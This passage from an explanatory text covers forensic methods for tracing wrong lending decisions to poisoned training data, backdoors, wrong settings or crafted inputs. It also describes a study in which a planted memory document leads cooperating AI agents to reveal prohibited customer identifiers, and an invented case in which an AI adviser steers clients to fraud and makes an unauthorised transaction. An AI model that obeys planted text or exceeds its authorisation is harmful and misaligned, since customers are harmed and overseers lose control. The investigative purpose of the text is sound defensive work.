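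They also found that the penalty chosen on trusted images rose with the share of poisoned data, up to a point. An unusually strong penalty may therefore be a result of bad data and not a separate fault. Earlier studies kept the penalty fixed while adding poisoned data, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say makes models look more vulnerable than they need to be.

Many firms don't have a trusted set and choose settings by cross-validation, which divides the training file into parts and tests on each part in turn. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that every part then contains poison. Suppose the invented lender's program chooses between penalties of 0.001 and 1,000 by comparing the average loss on 2,000 held-back loans. With sound labels, the wrong penalty raises the expected loss by about 0.004, and the program would choose it by chance in roughly one search in 25. With the 70 false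 labels spread over the whole file, the wrong penalty raises the expected loss by only about 0.0005, and the program would choose it in about one search in four.

In that case nobody typed a wrong setting, and the change record would show only a routine automatic search. If the investigator corrects the labels but keeps the penalty of 1,000, the score is 7.7%, and the Shapley method attributes about half of the total fall to the penalty. If she also repeats the search on the corrected file, it will probably choose 0.001 and the score will return to 15%. When a program chooses the settings, the approved setting is the search procedure, so she should rerun that procedure on the trusted data. The data's share of the fall then includes any error that reached the model through the choice of penalty.

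### When trusted data or computing time is short

If no trusted file exists, the investigator can check a sample of labels against payment records. She should sample the group that the disputed decision concerns. In the poisoned file, 70 of the 920 high-debt loans marked as repaid had defaulted. If she checks 50 of those 920, the chance of finding no false label is only about 2%. If she checks 50 loans marked as repaid from the whole file, the chance is about 69%.

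A sample of 50 can show that the labels are bad, but it estimates the correct default rate only roughly, with a standard error of more than three percentage points. Checking all 920 would give the exact rate for this group. The lender could also train on a file from before the suspected change, but a difference between the two models could then come from drift.

Even a small trusted set can help. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used 500 or 1,000 trusted images alongside 5,000 training images, and a larger trusted set didn't always give better results. A well-chosen penalty can reduce the damage from poisoned data but cannot restore the true labels. The invented lender would gain nothing from such a penalty, since its approved penalty is already close to zero.

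The investigator can save computing time by reusing existing models. The deployed model covers one of the four combinations, and the reference model from the earlier replay test may cover trusted data with approved settings. If it does, only two are left to train, before any repeats with different seeds. She should also change all the doubtful settings together at first. Testing the data and each of three settings separately would take 16 combinations, which she needs only if the settings matter as a group.

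Training on part of the file takes less computation but gives less precise results. A tenth of the invented file contains only about 100 high-debt loans, so the standard error of a 15% default rate is 3.6 percentage points. The investigator also has to reduce the penalty in proportion to the file. A penalty of 1,000 on 1,000 loans acts like 10,000 on the full file, so the investigator would have to use 100 to reproduce the original fault.

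For large models, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues estimated how a change in the penalty would affect the error on trusted data after a limited number of training steps, without training the model fully each time. Too few steps make the estimate unreliable. An investigator could also use machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of chosen records from a finished model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues called it a partial answer to the wider problem of correcting models after release. An investigator who uses unlearning in place of retraining should first test both methods on a model small enough to retrain, and check that they give the same score.

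## Tracing a wrong decision to particular training records

Retraining on trusted data can show that the lender's training file caused a wrong approval, but it doesn't identify the records responsible. The investigator needs those records because they may lead to a supplier or an employee, and because the lender may have used them in other models. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) call this task poison traceback. The investigator starts from one wrong output and looks for the training records that produced it.

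She cannot test every combination, since there are about 10^180 ways to choose 70 loans out of 10,000. She could test loans one at a time, but she would learn little, because a single false label barely changes the score. Shan and colleagues argue that poisoning usually works through a group of records whose individual effects are small, so their method searches for groups.

### Forgetting one group at a time

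The method needs the neural network, its whole training file, and the disputed case with its wrong answer.

1. Give each record a position that reflects its effect on the model. The method calculates how the parameters in the network's last layer would change if the model were taught to be completely unsure about that record, giving every possible answer the same probability.
2. Divide the records into two clusters by position.
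3. Make the model forget one cluster. Further training teaches it to be unsure about those records while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. Run the disputed case through the altered model. If the wrong answer is at least as likely as before, the cluster is innocent and the investigator discards it.
5. Split the remaining records again, and repeat until no split produces an innocent cluster. The records that remain are the suspects.

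The test in step 4 is

ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ) ≤ ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ)

where F is the deployed model, F⁻ the model after forgetting the cluster, xₐ the disputed input and yₐ the wrong answer. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in yₐ. Sound records work against the wrong answer, so forgetting them should make the model more confident in it.

In one image test, the average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence. Forgetting an unpoisoned cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98% confidence), and forgetting the poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

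### The method on the invented lender

In the backdoor example, 20 fabricated high-debt loans carry a broker code and are marked as repaid. The model gives a high-debt applicant who uses the code a 5.5% chance of not repaying. The first split separates the 9,000 ordinary-debt loans from the rest, and the second separates the 1,000 genuine high-debt loans from the 20 fabricated ones. A model this small is easy to retrain, so the table compares forgetting a group with retraining without it.

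| Group removed | Confidence after retraining | Confidence after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 9,000 ordinary-debt loans | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 1,000 genuine high-debt loans | Over 99.9% | 89.4% |
| 20 loans with the code | 85.0% | 57% |

With retraining, the method discards both genuine groups and finds exactly the 20 fabricated loans. With forgetting, it stops too early, leaving 1,020 suspects, of which 2% are fabricated. This happens because training the model to give equal probabilities for genuine high-debt loans also lowers its confidence about the applicant, who has high debt too, so those loans look partly responsible. A neural network can more easily forget one group without affecting another, and in the published tests forgetting innocent clusters did raise confidence. But Rose, in class slides on *Poison Forensics*, questions whether this step removes what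 the model learned, and asks what the fastest way to produce equal probabilities would be. A network might just learn to recognise the cluster and output equal probabilities for it.

The method cannot find the 70 false labels in the invented file. A record's position depends on the borrower's facts, not the label, so the loans falsely labelled as repaid have the same position as every other high-debt loan. The method would discard the ordinary-debt loans and report all 1,000 high-debt loans, only 7% of which have false labels. A real file has more fields, which would spread the loans out, but the mislabelled ones would form a separate cluster only if they also differed from the others in those fields.

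### Results on images and malware

Shan and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one dataset of malicious and harmless Windows programs, but not on financial data. Three of the six attacks changed the labels of the poisoned records and added a yellow square, a calculated pattern or a pair of glasses as a trigger. The other three left the labels correct. Two of these made almost invisible changes to training images so that the model would misjudge one chosen picture, and the third planted a backdoor in a malware detector.

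Precision is the share of suspected records that were actually poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the method found. Each row is an average over 1,000 disputed cases.

| Attack | Training records | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Changed labels* | | | | |
| Yellow square, small images | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square, large images | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
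| Calculated pattern, faces | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Glasses, faces | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| *Correct labels* | | | | |
| Bullseye Polytope, small images | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope, large images | 1,281,167 | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew, small images | 50,000 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew, large images | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
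| Malware backdoor | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

These times are for one machine with a single graphics processor and would be acceptable in most investigations. The poisoned records the method missed had mostly done little harm. When the researchers repeated the glasses attack without the poisoned records the method had missed, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of poisoned records at random.

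They also adapted four existing defences against poisoning for use after an attack. Two did well against the yellow square and the calculated pattern but failed on the glasses and the malware. On the malware, one had a precision of 2% and the other found nothing.

The malware test is the closest to lending, because each program is a row of 2,351 numbers, like a loan record with very many fields. But the model was a neural network, whereas many lenders use tree-based models, and the attacker had planted a consistent pattern. The disguised transfers in the fraud simulation by Paladini and colleagues would probably be harder to trace, because the attacker fitted each one to the victim's habits.

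Attackers who knew the method tried to defeat it by making poisoned records resemble sound ones, adding harmless records in between, or splitting the poisoned records into separate groups. These changes usually weakened the attack before they did much damage to the traceback. According to the paper's overview, precision and recall never fell by as much as 4%, but in one of the paper's tests precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. By then the attack succeeded only 21% of the time.

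### Poisoning or an ordinary mistake

The same procedure can suggest whether poisoning was involved. An ordinary mistake, or an input altered to fool a sound model, depends on the model's overall shape, which all the training data helped to form, so making the model forget either half of the file should weaken the wrong answer. If the first split produces no innocent cluster, the investigator stops and looks for another cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on four types of altered input and on ordinary mistakes, with 100 of each for every dataset. The method produced no false findings of poisoning in these 2,500 cases.

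The method also gives the right answer for the invented applicant who reported a debt of 0.82 to the sound model. The model is 92% confident that she will repay. Forgetting the ordinary-debt loans lowers this to 67%, and forgetting the high-debt loans lowers it to 85%. Both groups therefore contributed to the prediction, so the method correctly rules out poisoning.

But the toy model can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a borrower with ordinary debt is correctly scored at 5% but then defaults, and the lender treats the approval as a mistake. Forgetting the high-debt loans has no effect on her score, so the method discards them and reports poisoning even though the file is clean. This happens because the toy model fits each debt group separately. A lender could measure how often this happens with its own model by running the method on decisions it knows involved no poisoning.

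The method also assumes that the disputed case is typical of the attack. Its mathematical justification applies to the average loss over all the inputs the attacker might exploit, but the investigator usually has only one. Rose accepts this assumption for the simple yellow-square attack but questions it for more sophisticated ones. If an attacker has planted two broker codes, an approval that used one provides little information about the loans with the other, so the investigator needs a disputed case for each.

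### Influence functions

An older approach estimates the effect of each record separately. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to estimate, without retraining, how a prediction would change if one training record counted slightly more:

influence of z on z_test = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is a training record, z_test is the disputed case and θ stands for the finished parameters.
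- ∇L(z, θ) is the list of slopes of the loss on the training record, one for each parameter. It measures how hard the record pulls on the model.
- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the whole file holds the parameters in place, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns a pull into a movement.
- ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ turns that movement into a change in the loss on the disputed case.

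Removing a record from a file of n records lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in loss is −1/n times the influence. Under this definition, a record with positive influence increases the loss on the disputed case. Other work reverses the sign, including *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), where a positive score means that removing the record would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. An investigator who confuses the two conventions will search the records with the wrong sign.

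In an experiment that resembles a lending dispute, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the 24 children under ten had returned, but the researchers deleted 20 who had not, so three of the four remaining children had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. Its weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when the researchers traced one wrong prediction to the training records, they found that the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

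All four records were true. Influence can therefore lead an investigator to the part of the file where something is wrong, but cannot identify deleted records. If a supplier had left out 76 high-debt defaults, the investigator would have to compare the file with the supplier's own accounts to find them.

### Which loans push the score down

In the invented lender's model, the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. Removing one high-debt loan changes the high-debt score by about

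(p − y) / 1,000

where p is the score, 0.08 in the poisoned model, and y is the loan's label, 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Ordinary-debt loans have no effect on this score. The table gives the effect of having each loan in the file.

| Loans in the poisoned file | Number | Effect of one loan on the high-debt score | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debt | 9,000 | None | None |
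| High debt, recorded as defaults | 80 | +0.092 points | +7.36 points |
| High debt, genuinely repaid | 850 | −0.008 points | −6.80 points |
| High debt, falsely marked as repaid | 70 | −0.008 points | −0.56 points |

The 920 loans marked as repaid lower the score, and the falsely marked ones have the same effect as the genuine ones. The formula uses only the debt and the label, which are identical for both groups, so no calculation on this file can tell them apart. If the investigator sorts the loans by the size of their influence, the 80 true defaults come first.

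More information about the borrowers would help. Suppose the file also records earlier missed payments, which 60% of high-debt defaulters have but only 10% of those who repaid. Of the 920 loans marked as repaid, 127 would have missed payments, and 42 of those labels (33%) would be false, compared with 8% of all 920. A model that used this field would predict more defaults among these 127 borrowers, so each "repaid" label would conflict with its prediction about seven times as strongly as one without missed payments. The investigator could check those loans first.

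Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the spam labels at random in a set of 4,147 emails. They found the false labels faster by checking the emails in order of influence than by checking at random or starting with the highest loss. An attacker who changes labels only for borrowers who look safe would be harder to catch this way.

Adding up individual influences becomes less accurate for larger groups. Based on the table, removing the 70 false loans should raise the high-debt score by 0.56 points, but the actual rise is 0.60. That is close enough here, but Koh and Liang left the effect of large groups as an open question. Influence functions also work less well on complex models. When Shan and colleagues used them to trace the yellow-square attack on small images, precision and recall were both below 69%. On the large images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

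### Following the gradients during training

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by looking at how the model learned. In the ideal version of their method, TracIn, each training step uses one record, and that record gets the credit for any change in the loss on the disputed case. The credits add up to the total change during training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this setup unrealistic, because training on one record at a time would be far too slow. The practical version uses copies of the model saved during training, known as checkpoints:

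influence of z on z_test = sum over checkpoints of ηₜ × ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z_test, θₜ)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate and θₜ the parameters at checkpoint t. The dot product is positive when training on z also lowers the loss on the disputed case. The calculation is much simpler, but it needs checkpoints that a lender may not have kept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

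TracIn can give a different result from removing the record. Ordinary-debt loans helped set the invented model's intercept during training, so TracIn assigns them some influence over a high-debt applicant's score, even though removing one of them would leave that score unchanged.

Both methods also tend to underrate records that the model has learned well, because a low loss usually means small slopes. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls this the low-loss penalty and corrects it by rescaling the slopes, which often improved the estimates tenfold or more. In the invented backdoor example, TracIn, using only the finished model, gives each of the 850 genuine high-debt repayments more than twice as much influence on an applicant who uses the code as it gives each of the 20 fabricated loans. Rescaling every record's slopes to the same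 length puts the fabricated loans first, with a score of 1.00 against 0.91. The correction doesn't help with the 70 false labels, because their slopes are identical to those of genuine repayments.

### Methods for tree models

Many lenders use boosted trees, which place a borrower in one final group, or leaf, in each tree and add up the values of those leaves to get a score. The splits in a tree have no gradients, so the methods above do not apply directly. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) adapted influence functions by assuming that removing a record changes the leaf values but not the splits.

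Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) make the same assumption in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*. Their method, BoostIn, is a version of TracIn that treats each tree as a checkpoint. When a training record and the disputed case fall into the same leaf of a tree, BoostIn estimates how the record changed the leaf's value and therefore the loss on the disputed case. It then adds up these estimates across all the trees. BoostIn assigns no influence to a record that never shares a leaf with the disputed case.

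The researchers compared eight methods on 22 real tabular datasets with four common programs, including XGBoost. They removed or relabelled the records that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its predictions worsened. BoostIn performed as well as or better than the earlier influence method for trees and was more than 10,000 times faster. The earlier method was slower than retraining the model from scratch.

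Retraining without each record in turn did poorly at finding sets of influential records, although it is often called the gold standard. By definition, it does find the single most influential record, so it would suit Alparslan's attack, in which one false copy could reverse a random forest's prediction, but not an attack spread over 70 loans. Brophy and colleagues found that removing even one record often changed some of the splits, so the measured effect partly reflected a slightly different set of trees. The methods that keep the splits fixed avoid this problem, but they could miss poisoned records that worked mainly by changing where the trees split.

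BoostIn seems the sensible starting point for a lender that uses boosted trees. The study tested how well the methods predict the effects of changing records and whether they can find noisy labels. An investigator would still need to test BoostIn on deliberate attacks against loan data before relying on it to accuse anyone.

### Shared models, document stores and language models

In federated learning, the operator of the shared model never sees the banks' individual loans, so traceback looks for the bank that sent harmful updates. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that traceback methods of this kind typically assume that someone stored the gradient information during training. Storing it for ten banks, 1,000 rounds of training and a million parameters would take about 40 gigabytes, which is manageable if the banks agree to it in advance. The identified bank would then have to search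 its own records.

A lender might also use a language model that looks up documents before it answers, for example to tell staff which applicants need extra checks. If a planted document may have caused a wrong answer, the investigator only has to search the few texts the system retrieved for that answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a second language model to identify the planted texts. It reports better results than other traceback methods against three attacks on three datasets, and steady performance with 5 to 40 planted texts per question. The lender can delete a planted text without retraining anything, but should keep a copy as evidence.

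Tracing is harder when a language model learned the false information in training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* points out that neither stored gradients nor retrieved documents are available for models that complete computer code. The methods for shared models and document stores therefore do not apply to them.

Tools designed to trace attacks may also fail on ordinary errors. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried poisoning traceback on groups of cooperating AI agents that had failed without an attacker. It did not work well because, they explain, attacks often leave detectable traces, whereas ordinary failures build up from small missteps. Loan data are very different, but defaults that a collections department recorded late could cause a similar problem, because the delay may be all they have in common.

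### When the traceback blames the wrong party

An attacker may carefully design a disputed case so that the traceback blames an innocent data provider. Shan and colleagues warn of such false-flag attacks. They expect them to be difficult, because the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to fool both the model and the traceback, but they did not test this.

A cruder version needs no mathematics. Whoever plants the 20 fabricated loans could give them a rival broker's code and then send an application under the same code. The method would correctly identify the 20 loans, but the code on them would implicate the rival. The lender's records of who entered the loans would be much better evidence.

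Who gets blamed also depends on who can run a traceback. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list attribution to training data among the techniques that require white-box access, so a bank using a vendor's model normally needs the vendor to run it. A vendor that trained the model on its own data has an interest in the result. The bank could ask for the list of suspect records and the code, and have an independent expert repeat the analysis.

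### Checking a suspect cluster

An investigator with a list of suspect records should first find out where each one came from and compare them with the rest of the training data. If one supplier provided 10% of all loan records but 90% of the suspect ones, she has a specific source to examine. Shan and colleagues stress that information about where records came from must be accurate and resistant to tampering, and that a person should confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

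The times when a record was added and edited may be more revealing than anything in the loan itself. The 70 false repayments look like genuine ones in the training file, but the change history might show that somebody changed all 70 labels from "default" to "repaid" in a single evening. The investigator should check when each label was edited as well as when the loan entered the file, since a label can be changed long after the loan was added.

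She then compares the labels and other facts with payment records that the suspected person or supplier could not have changed. She should also check similar loans outside the cluster, preferably without knowing which loans came from the cluster. In the invented file, 7.6% of high-debt loans marked as repaid have false labels. If she checks 100 such loans from the cluster and finds 8 false labels, the traceback has done no better than picking loans at random.

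Finally, she retrains the model without the suspect records, with all other settings unchanged. For fabricated loans this is the right repair. If someone had added 875 repaid high-debt loans to the original file, removing them would bring the score back from 8% to 15%. False labels on real loans need correcting instead, and retraining alone cannot show that she has found the right ones:

| Change to the file with 70 false labels | High-debt score |
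|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| Remove the 70 false repayments | 8.6% |
| Remove 70 genuine repayments | 8.6% |
| Correct the 70 false labels | 15.0% |
| Relabel 70 genuine repayments as defaults | 15.0% |

Removing the 70 defaulted loans that were falsely marked as repaid leaves the applicant approved, because the training data then lacks those defaults. Marking 70 repaid loans as defaults restores the right score just as well as correcting the false labels, so a restored score doesn't show which labels were false. The investigator should therefore check the labels against payment records before retraining the model, then compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of similar, verified loans.

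If the corrected model refuses the loan, she should also run any other disputed approvals through it. The traceback searches only for the records behind the case it started from, so records from a separate attack on the same model could still be in the file.

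## Cases that fit several causes, and how to state a finding

Replay, retraining and traceback identify the cause in most of the invented cases, but some pairs of causes give the same result in every test of the model. To tell them apart, the investigator needs evidence from outside the model, which sometimes doesn't exist.

### A backdoor or an input tuned to one model

A backdoor and an input crafted for one model produce the same result in the replay test. In both cases, the applicant scores about 8% only when the deployed model receives the logged input. Either the model learned from poisoned loan records to respond to something in the application, or the training data are sound and the applicant found a weakness that this model acquired by chance.

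If the model is a neural network, the investigator can retrain it on the same data with different random seeds. If corrupted data planted a backdoor, most of the new models should learn it too, but they are less likely to share a weakness that arose by chance. This test isn't conclusive, because inputs that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data. Someone may also have planted the backdoor by editing the trained model's parameters. The retrained models would then lack it, but comparing the original model's parameters with the approved copy would reveal the edit.

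She can also retrain the model without the loans that share the suspect value. In the replay example, removing the nine fabricated loans raises the applicant's score to 15%.

This shows where the model learned the response, but not that anyone planted it. In an earlier example, 20 real borrowers with ordinary debt applied through one broker and repaid their loans, and a high-debt applicant who used the same broker code then scored 9.0%. This is a backdoor if an attacker arranged the 20 loans, but if the borrowers were ordinary customers and the later applicant merely noticed that the code helped, she exploited an innocent pattern. The training file, the parameters and her application are identical in both cases, so replaying the decision or retraining the model can't distinguish them. The investigator would have to find out whether the 20 borrowers knew each other or whether one person had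 repaid all their loans.

### Drift or slow poisoning

Suppose the lender retrains its model every month, and the recorded default rate of high-debt borrowers falls by half a point each time, from 15% to 8% over 14 months. Their score drops below the cut-off in the eleventh month. Interest rates may have fallen and made these borrowers safer. In that case, 8% is the right score and there is no fault. Or someone may have relabelled five defaults as repaid before each retraining, 70 in all. No single month looks unusual, because a change of half a point is well within the normal random variation for 1,000 loans.

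The survey by Chandrasekaran and colleagues lists separate detectors for drift and for poisoning. Some drift detectors track the model's error rate, and others compare the distribution of old and new data. Either kind could flag the falling default rate, whether drift or poisoning caused it. Some poisoning detectors look for outliers, but a few false repayments among hundreds of genuine ones would not stand out.

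Old loans provide better evidence. An improving economy doesn't change whether a borrower defaulted in 2023. If the January copy of the training file shows 150 defaults among a fixed set of old loans and the September copy shows 110, somebody has changed the records. If the lender kept no dated copies, the investigator can check the labels against payment records.

An attacker who adds real, repaid loans doesn't change the old labels. About 63 extra high-debt loans a month would lower the score to 8% over the same period, and every record would be true. The investigator could look for signs that the loans were artificial, such as repayment within days from linked accounts. But if the borrowers were genuine and the attacker was patient, the records might look exactly like those of a broker who had found the lender good customers.

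### A data error or an attack

A collections department that records 70 defaults late and an attacker who relabels 70 defaults as "repaid" can leave identical training files. The change history would normally show which happened, because a default recorded late starts as "repaid" and later changes to "default", while the attacker's records change from "default" to "repaid". Without a history, waiting may help the lender tell them apart, because a backlog should clear within a few months.

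Neither method works if an employee deliberately holds back the same 70 defaults. The file and its history would look the same as in an accidental backlog, so the investigator has to rely on messages, witnesses or evidence of who gained. Schneider and Breitinger suggest that investigators might sometimes presume malicious intent from the training data alone. That may be reasonable for records that no innocent process would produce, but defaults are often recorded late for innocent reasons.

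Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping open the null hypothesis that a properly working model produced the harmful result without any attack. They also warn that attackers may suppress logs, and that random variation in a model's answers gives attackers plausible deniability. So if the change history is missing, the lender may never have kept one, or someone may have deleted it.

### The Misattribution Gap

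An investigator can also blame the wrong cause when the evidence fits two causes and she considers only one. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied this problem in *The Misattribution Gap* (May 2026). They built a reporting system in which three AI agents share a memory, which is a database of documents they search by meaning. The first agent looks up company policies, the second summarises them, and the third writes a report for executives.

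The attacker uploads one document that reads like an ordinary compliance policy but leads the agents to include customer identifiers that privacy rules prohibit. The agents retrieve this document in later sessions and follow it. A firm that blames the model and retrains it leaves the document in the agents' memory, so the fault returns.

The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records, each alongside 90 genuine ones. Sixty-five of the planted documents changed the agents' behaviour and passed the two safety filters that the study used as its main test. In 59 of those cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority.

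Ahad and colleagues then applied three published methods for diagnosing failures from logs to 64 harmful cases, all caused by the planted documents:

- A method that narrows down the log by binary search blamed the model in all 64.
- A method that reads the whole log at once blamed the memory in 32 cases and the model in 32.
- A method that goes through the log step by step returned "ambiguous" for all 64.

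The paper's abstract reports that the attribution system identified the model as the cause every time, but only one method did so. The methods were originally designed to find which agent caused a failure and when, not whether the memory or the model was at fault. Because every case had the same true cause, the experiment doesn't show how the binary-search method behaves when the model is at fault. If it always identifies the model as the cause, its answer isn't evidence either way.

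Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that session records cannot distinguish between the two causes. They argue that any series of logs from a system with a poisoned memory could also have come from a system with a clean memory and a badly trained model. They construct the second system by replacing the planted document with a harmless one and training the agents to reveal identifiers at the same rate.

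The proof depends on some doubtful assumptions. Its logs include the documents each agent retrieved, which differ between the two systems. The proof disregards this difference because the planted document looks like genuine policy and no filter flags it, but an investigator could ask the compliance department whether it had issued that policy. The proof also assumes that searches would find the harmless document just as often, because the vector that represents it has the same magnitude. Search rankings usually depend on the vector's direction, so equal magnitude does not guarantee this.

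The largest gap is between what reading logs and running tests can show. Ahad and colleagues claim that even red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, could not tell the causes apart. But if the investigator ran the agents with a clean memory, a badly trained model would still reveal identifiers and a sound one mostly would not. The researchers' own measurements use this difference by comparing each poisoned run with a run without the planted document.

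They also designed a test that removes documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the system after each removal until the harm stops. It found the planted document in 21 of the 24 scenarios where the harm could be reproduced, and flagged no document in 14 harmless scenarios. The researchers adjusted the experiment over six rounds before it met all their targets, so these rates may be somewhat optimistic. In the three failures, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, which they attribute to clinical vocabulary accumulated in the memory.

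A credit model without a memory is easier to investigate because its score depends only on its parameters and the input, but different causes can still produce the same scores. The invented lender's mistyped penalty of 1,000 gives scores of 5.9% for ordinary debt and 7.7% for high debt. An attacker could produce the same scores under the approved settings by relabelling 73 high-debt defaults as repaid and 73 ordinary-debt repayments as defaults. An investigator could not distinguish the two causes from a log of inputs, scores and decisions, however long. With the training file and the settings, the investigator could do so in minutes, but a bank that uses a vendor's model may have neither.

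Stored customer data can also act like a memory. One false record in a customer's payment history affects a fraud detector's later scores, and retraining the detector would not remove the record.

### Three findings about one financial adviser

Dehghantanha and Homayoun constructed an incident in which a financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant. The assistant can look up documents and customer histories and carry out transactions. Over several weeks, it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the incident, and the possible causes include poisoned fine-tuning data (examples used to train a finished model further), a corrupted document, hidden instructions in the text the assistant reads, a model update and a weak authorisation check.

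| Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the assistant | The model and its training data | The behaviour traces back to poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
| Advice firm | Prompts, documents, transaction and policy-check records | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Reported outputs and an imitation of the model | The harm was systematic, but the cause could lie in the model or its inputs | Low |

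The confidence levels are only illustrative, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the incident and its cause. The provider's "high" looks generous because it depends on tracing outputs to training data, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun elsewhere describe such techniques as indicators that are often approximate and hard to reproduce in large models. The firm's replay shows that the document was not enough by itself to cause the incident, but it could still have contributed together with the poisoned examples. The regulator cannot check either finding, because the provider has updated the model since the incident.

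In the story, the firm combines the evidence in one incident report and grades each claim separately, which is more useful than a single grade for the whole report. The firm took its conclusion about poisoning from the provider's analysis, so a reader should not count the two documents as independent confirmations.

### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

It is hard to say what a "medium" finding and a "low" finding amount to together. Schneider and Breitinger propose asking how likely a suspect model is to have made the observed decisions, compared with other models. Bayes' rule makes a similar comparison between causes:

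P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / (the sum of this product over all causes)

P(cause) is the probability of the cause before the investigator sees the evidence. P(evidence | cause), the likelihood, is the probability of getting that evidence if the cause is the true one.

The figures in the table are invented. "None of these" covers data errors, drift, coding errors, honest mistakes in the input and sound decisions that only look wrong.

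| | Poisoned data | Wrong setting | Crafted input | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 35% | 20% | 40% |
| Likelihood that the reference model decides correctly on the logged input | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after this result | 11% | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| Likelihood that retraining on the deployed data with approved settings repeats the fault | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
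| Probability after this result | 52% | 20% | 3% | 26% |
| Likelihood that traceback finds a suspect cluster from one source | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Probability after this result | 92% | 2% | Under 1% | 6% |

For the first result, the four products are 0.045, 0.315, 0.02 and 0.04, which add up to 0.42. Dividing 0.045 by 0.42 gives 11% for poisoned data. A wrong setting rises to 75%, because the result is equally likely under both causes and a wrong setting was seven times as probable at the start. Retraining with the approved settings then makes poisoning the more probable of the two. It should have removed a fault caused by a wrong setting, so the repeated fault is 18 times as likely under poisoning as under a wrong setting.

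The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure for poisoning. In the next table, the other three causes keep their relative sizes.

| Starting probability of poisoning | After replay and retraining | After traceback as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 17% | 68% |
| 5% | 52% | 92% |
| 20% | 84% | 98% |

After three results that all point towards poisoning, an investigator who initially thought it extremely rare should still be doubtful, while one who initially put its probability at 20% would be nearly certain.

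### When the tests are not independent

The investigator can multiply the likelihoods only if the tests are independent given the cause, meaning that if she knew the true cause, one test's result would not help her predict another's. Five runs of the same replay are clearly not independent, because they all give the same evidence. Less obviously, retraining and traceback may also be dependent, since both use the same training file. If the traceback result was almost certain once retraining had repeated the fault, she should leave the traceback out and stop at 52%.

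Vague categories cause a similar problem. Suppose that 2 of the 40 percentage points for "none of these" belong to data errors, such as a supplier's faulty export. A data error would be as likely as poisoning to produce each of the three results (0.9, 0.9 and 0.8). The other 38 points can have likelihoods low enough to keep the group's averages at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. If the investigator treats data errors as a separate cause, the final probability of poisoning is 69% instead of 92%, and that of a data error is 28%.

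The 92% was too high because the first test rules out most of the innocent explanations but not data errors. The innocent explanations that remain are much more likely to produce the later results than the average for the whole group.

The probability that corrupted training data caused the error is now about 97%. But the three tests did not separate the two kinds of corruption, so the ratio between them is still 5 to 2. The change history could shift that ratio. If it showed that one account had altered all the suspect labels in a single evening, and this was ten times as likely under poisoning as under any other cause, the probability of poisoning would rise to about 96%.

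### How often each cause occurs

Nobody appears to have published reliable figures on how often poisoned data, wrong settings or altered inputs cause wrong financial decisions. The closest official count covers a different problem, major incidents affecting financial firms' computer systems, which EU law requires firms to report. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 such incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. System failures and external events were the main causes. According to Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT related incidents under DORA* (2026), only 10% were related to cybersecurity.

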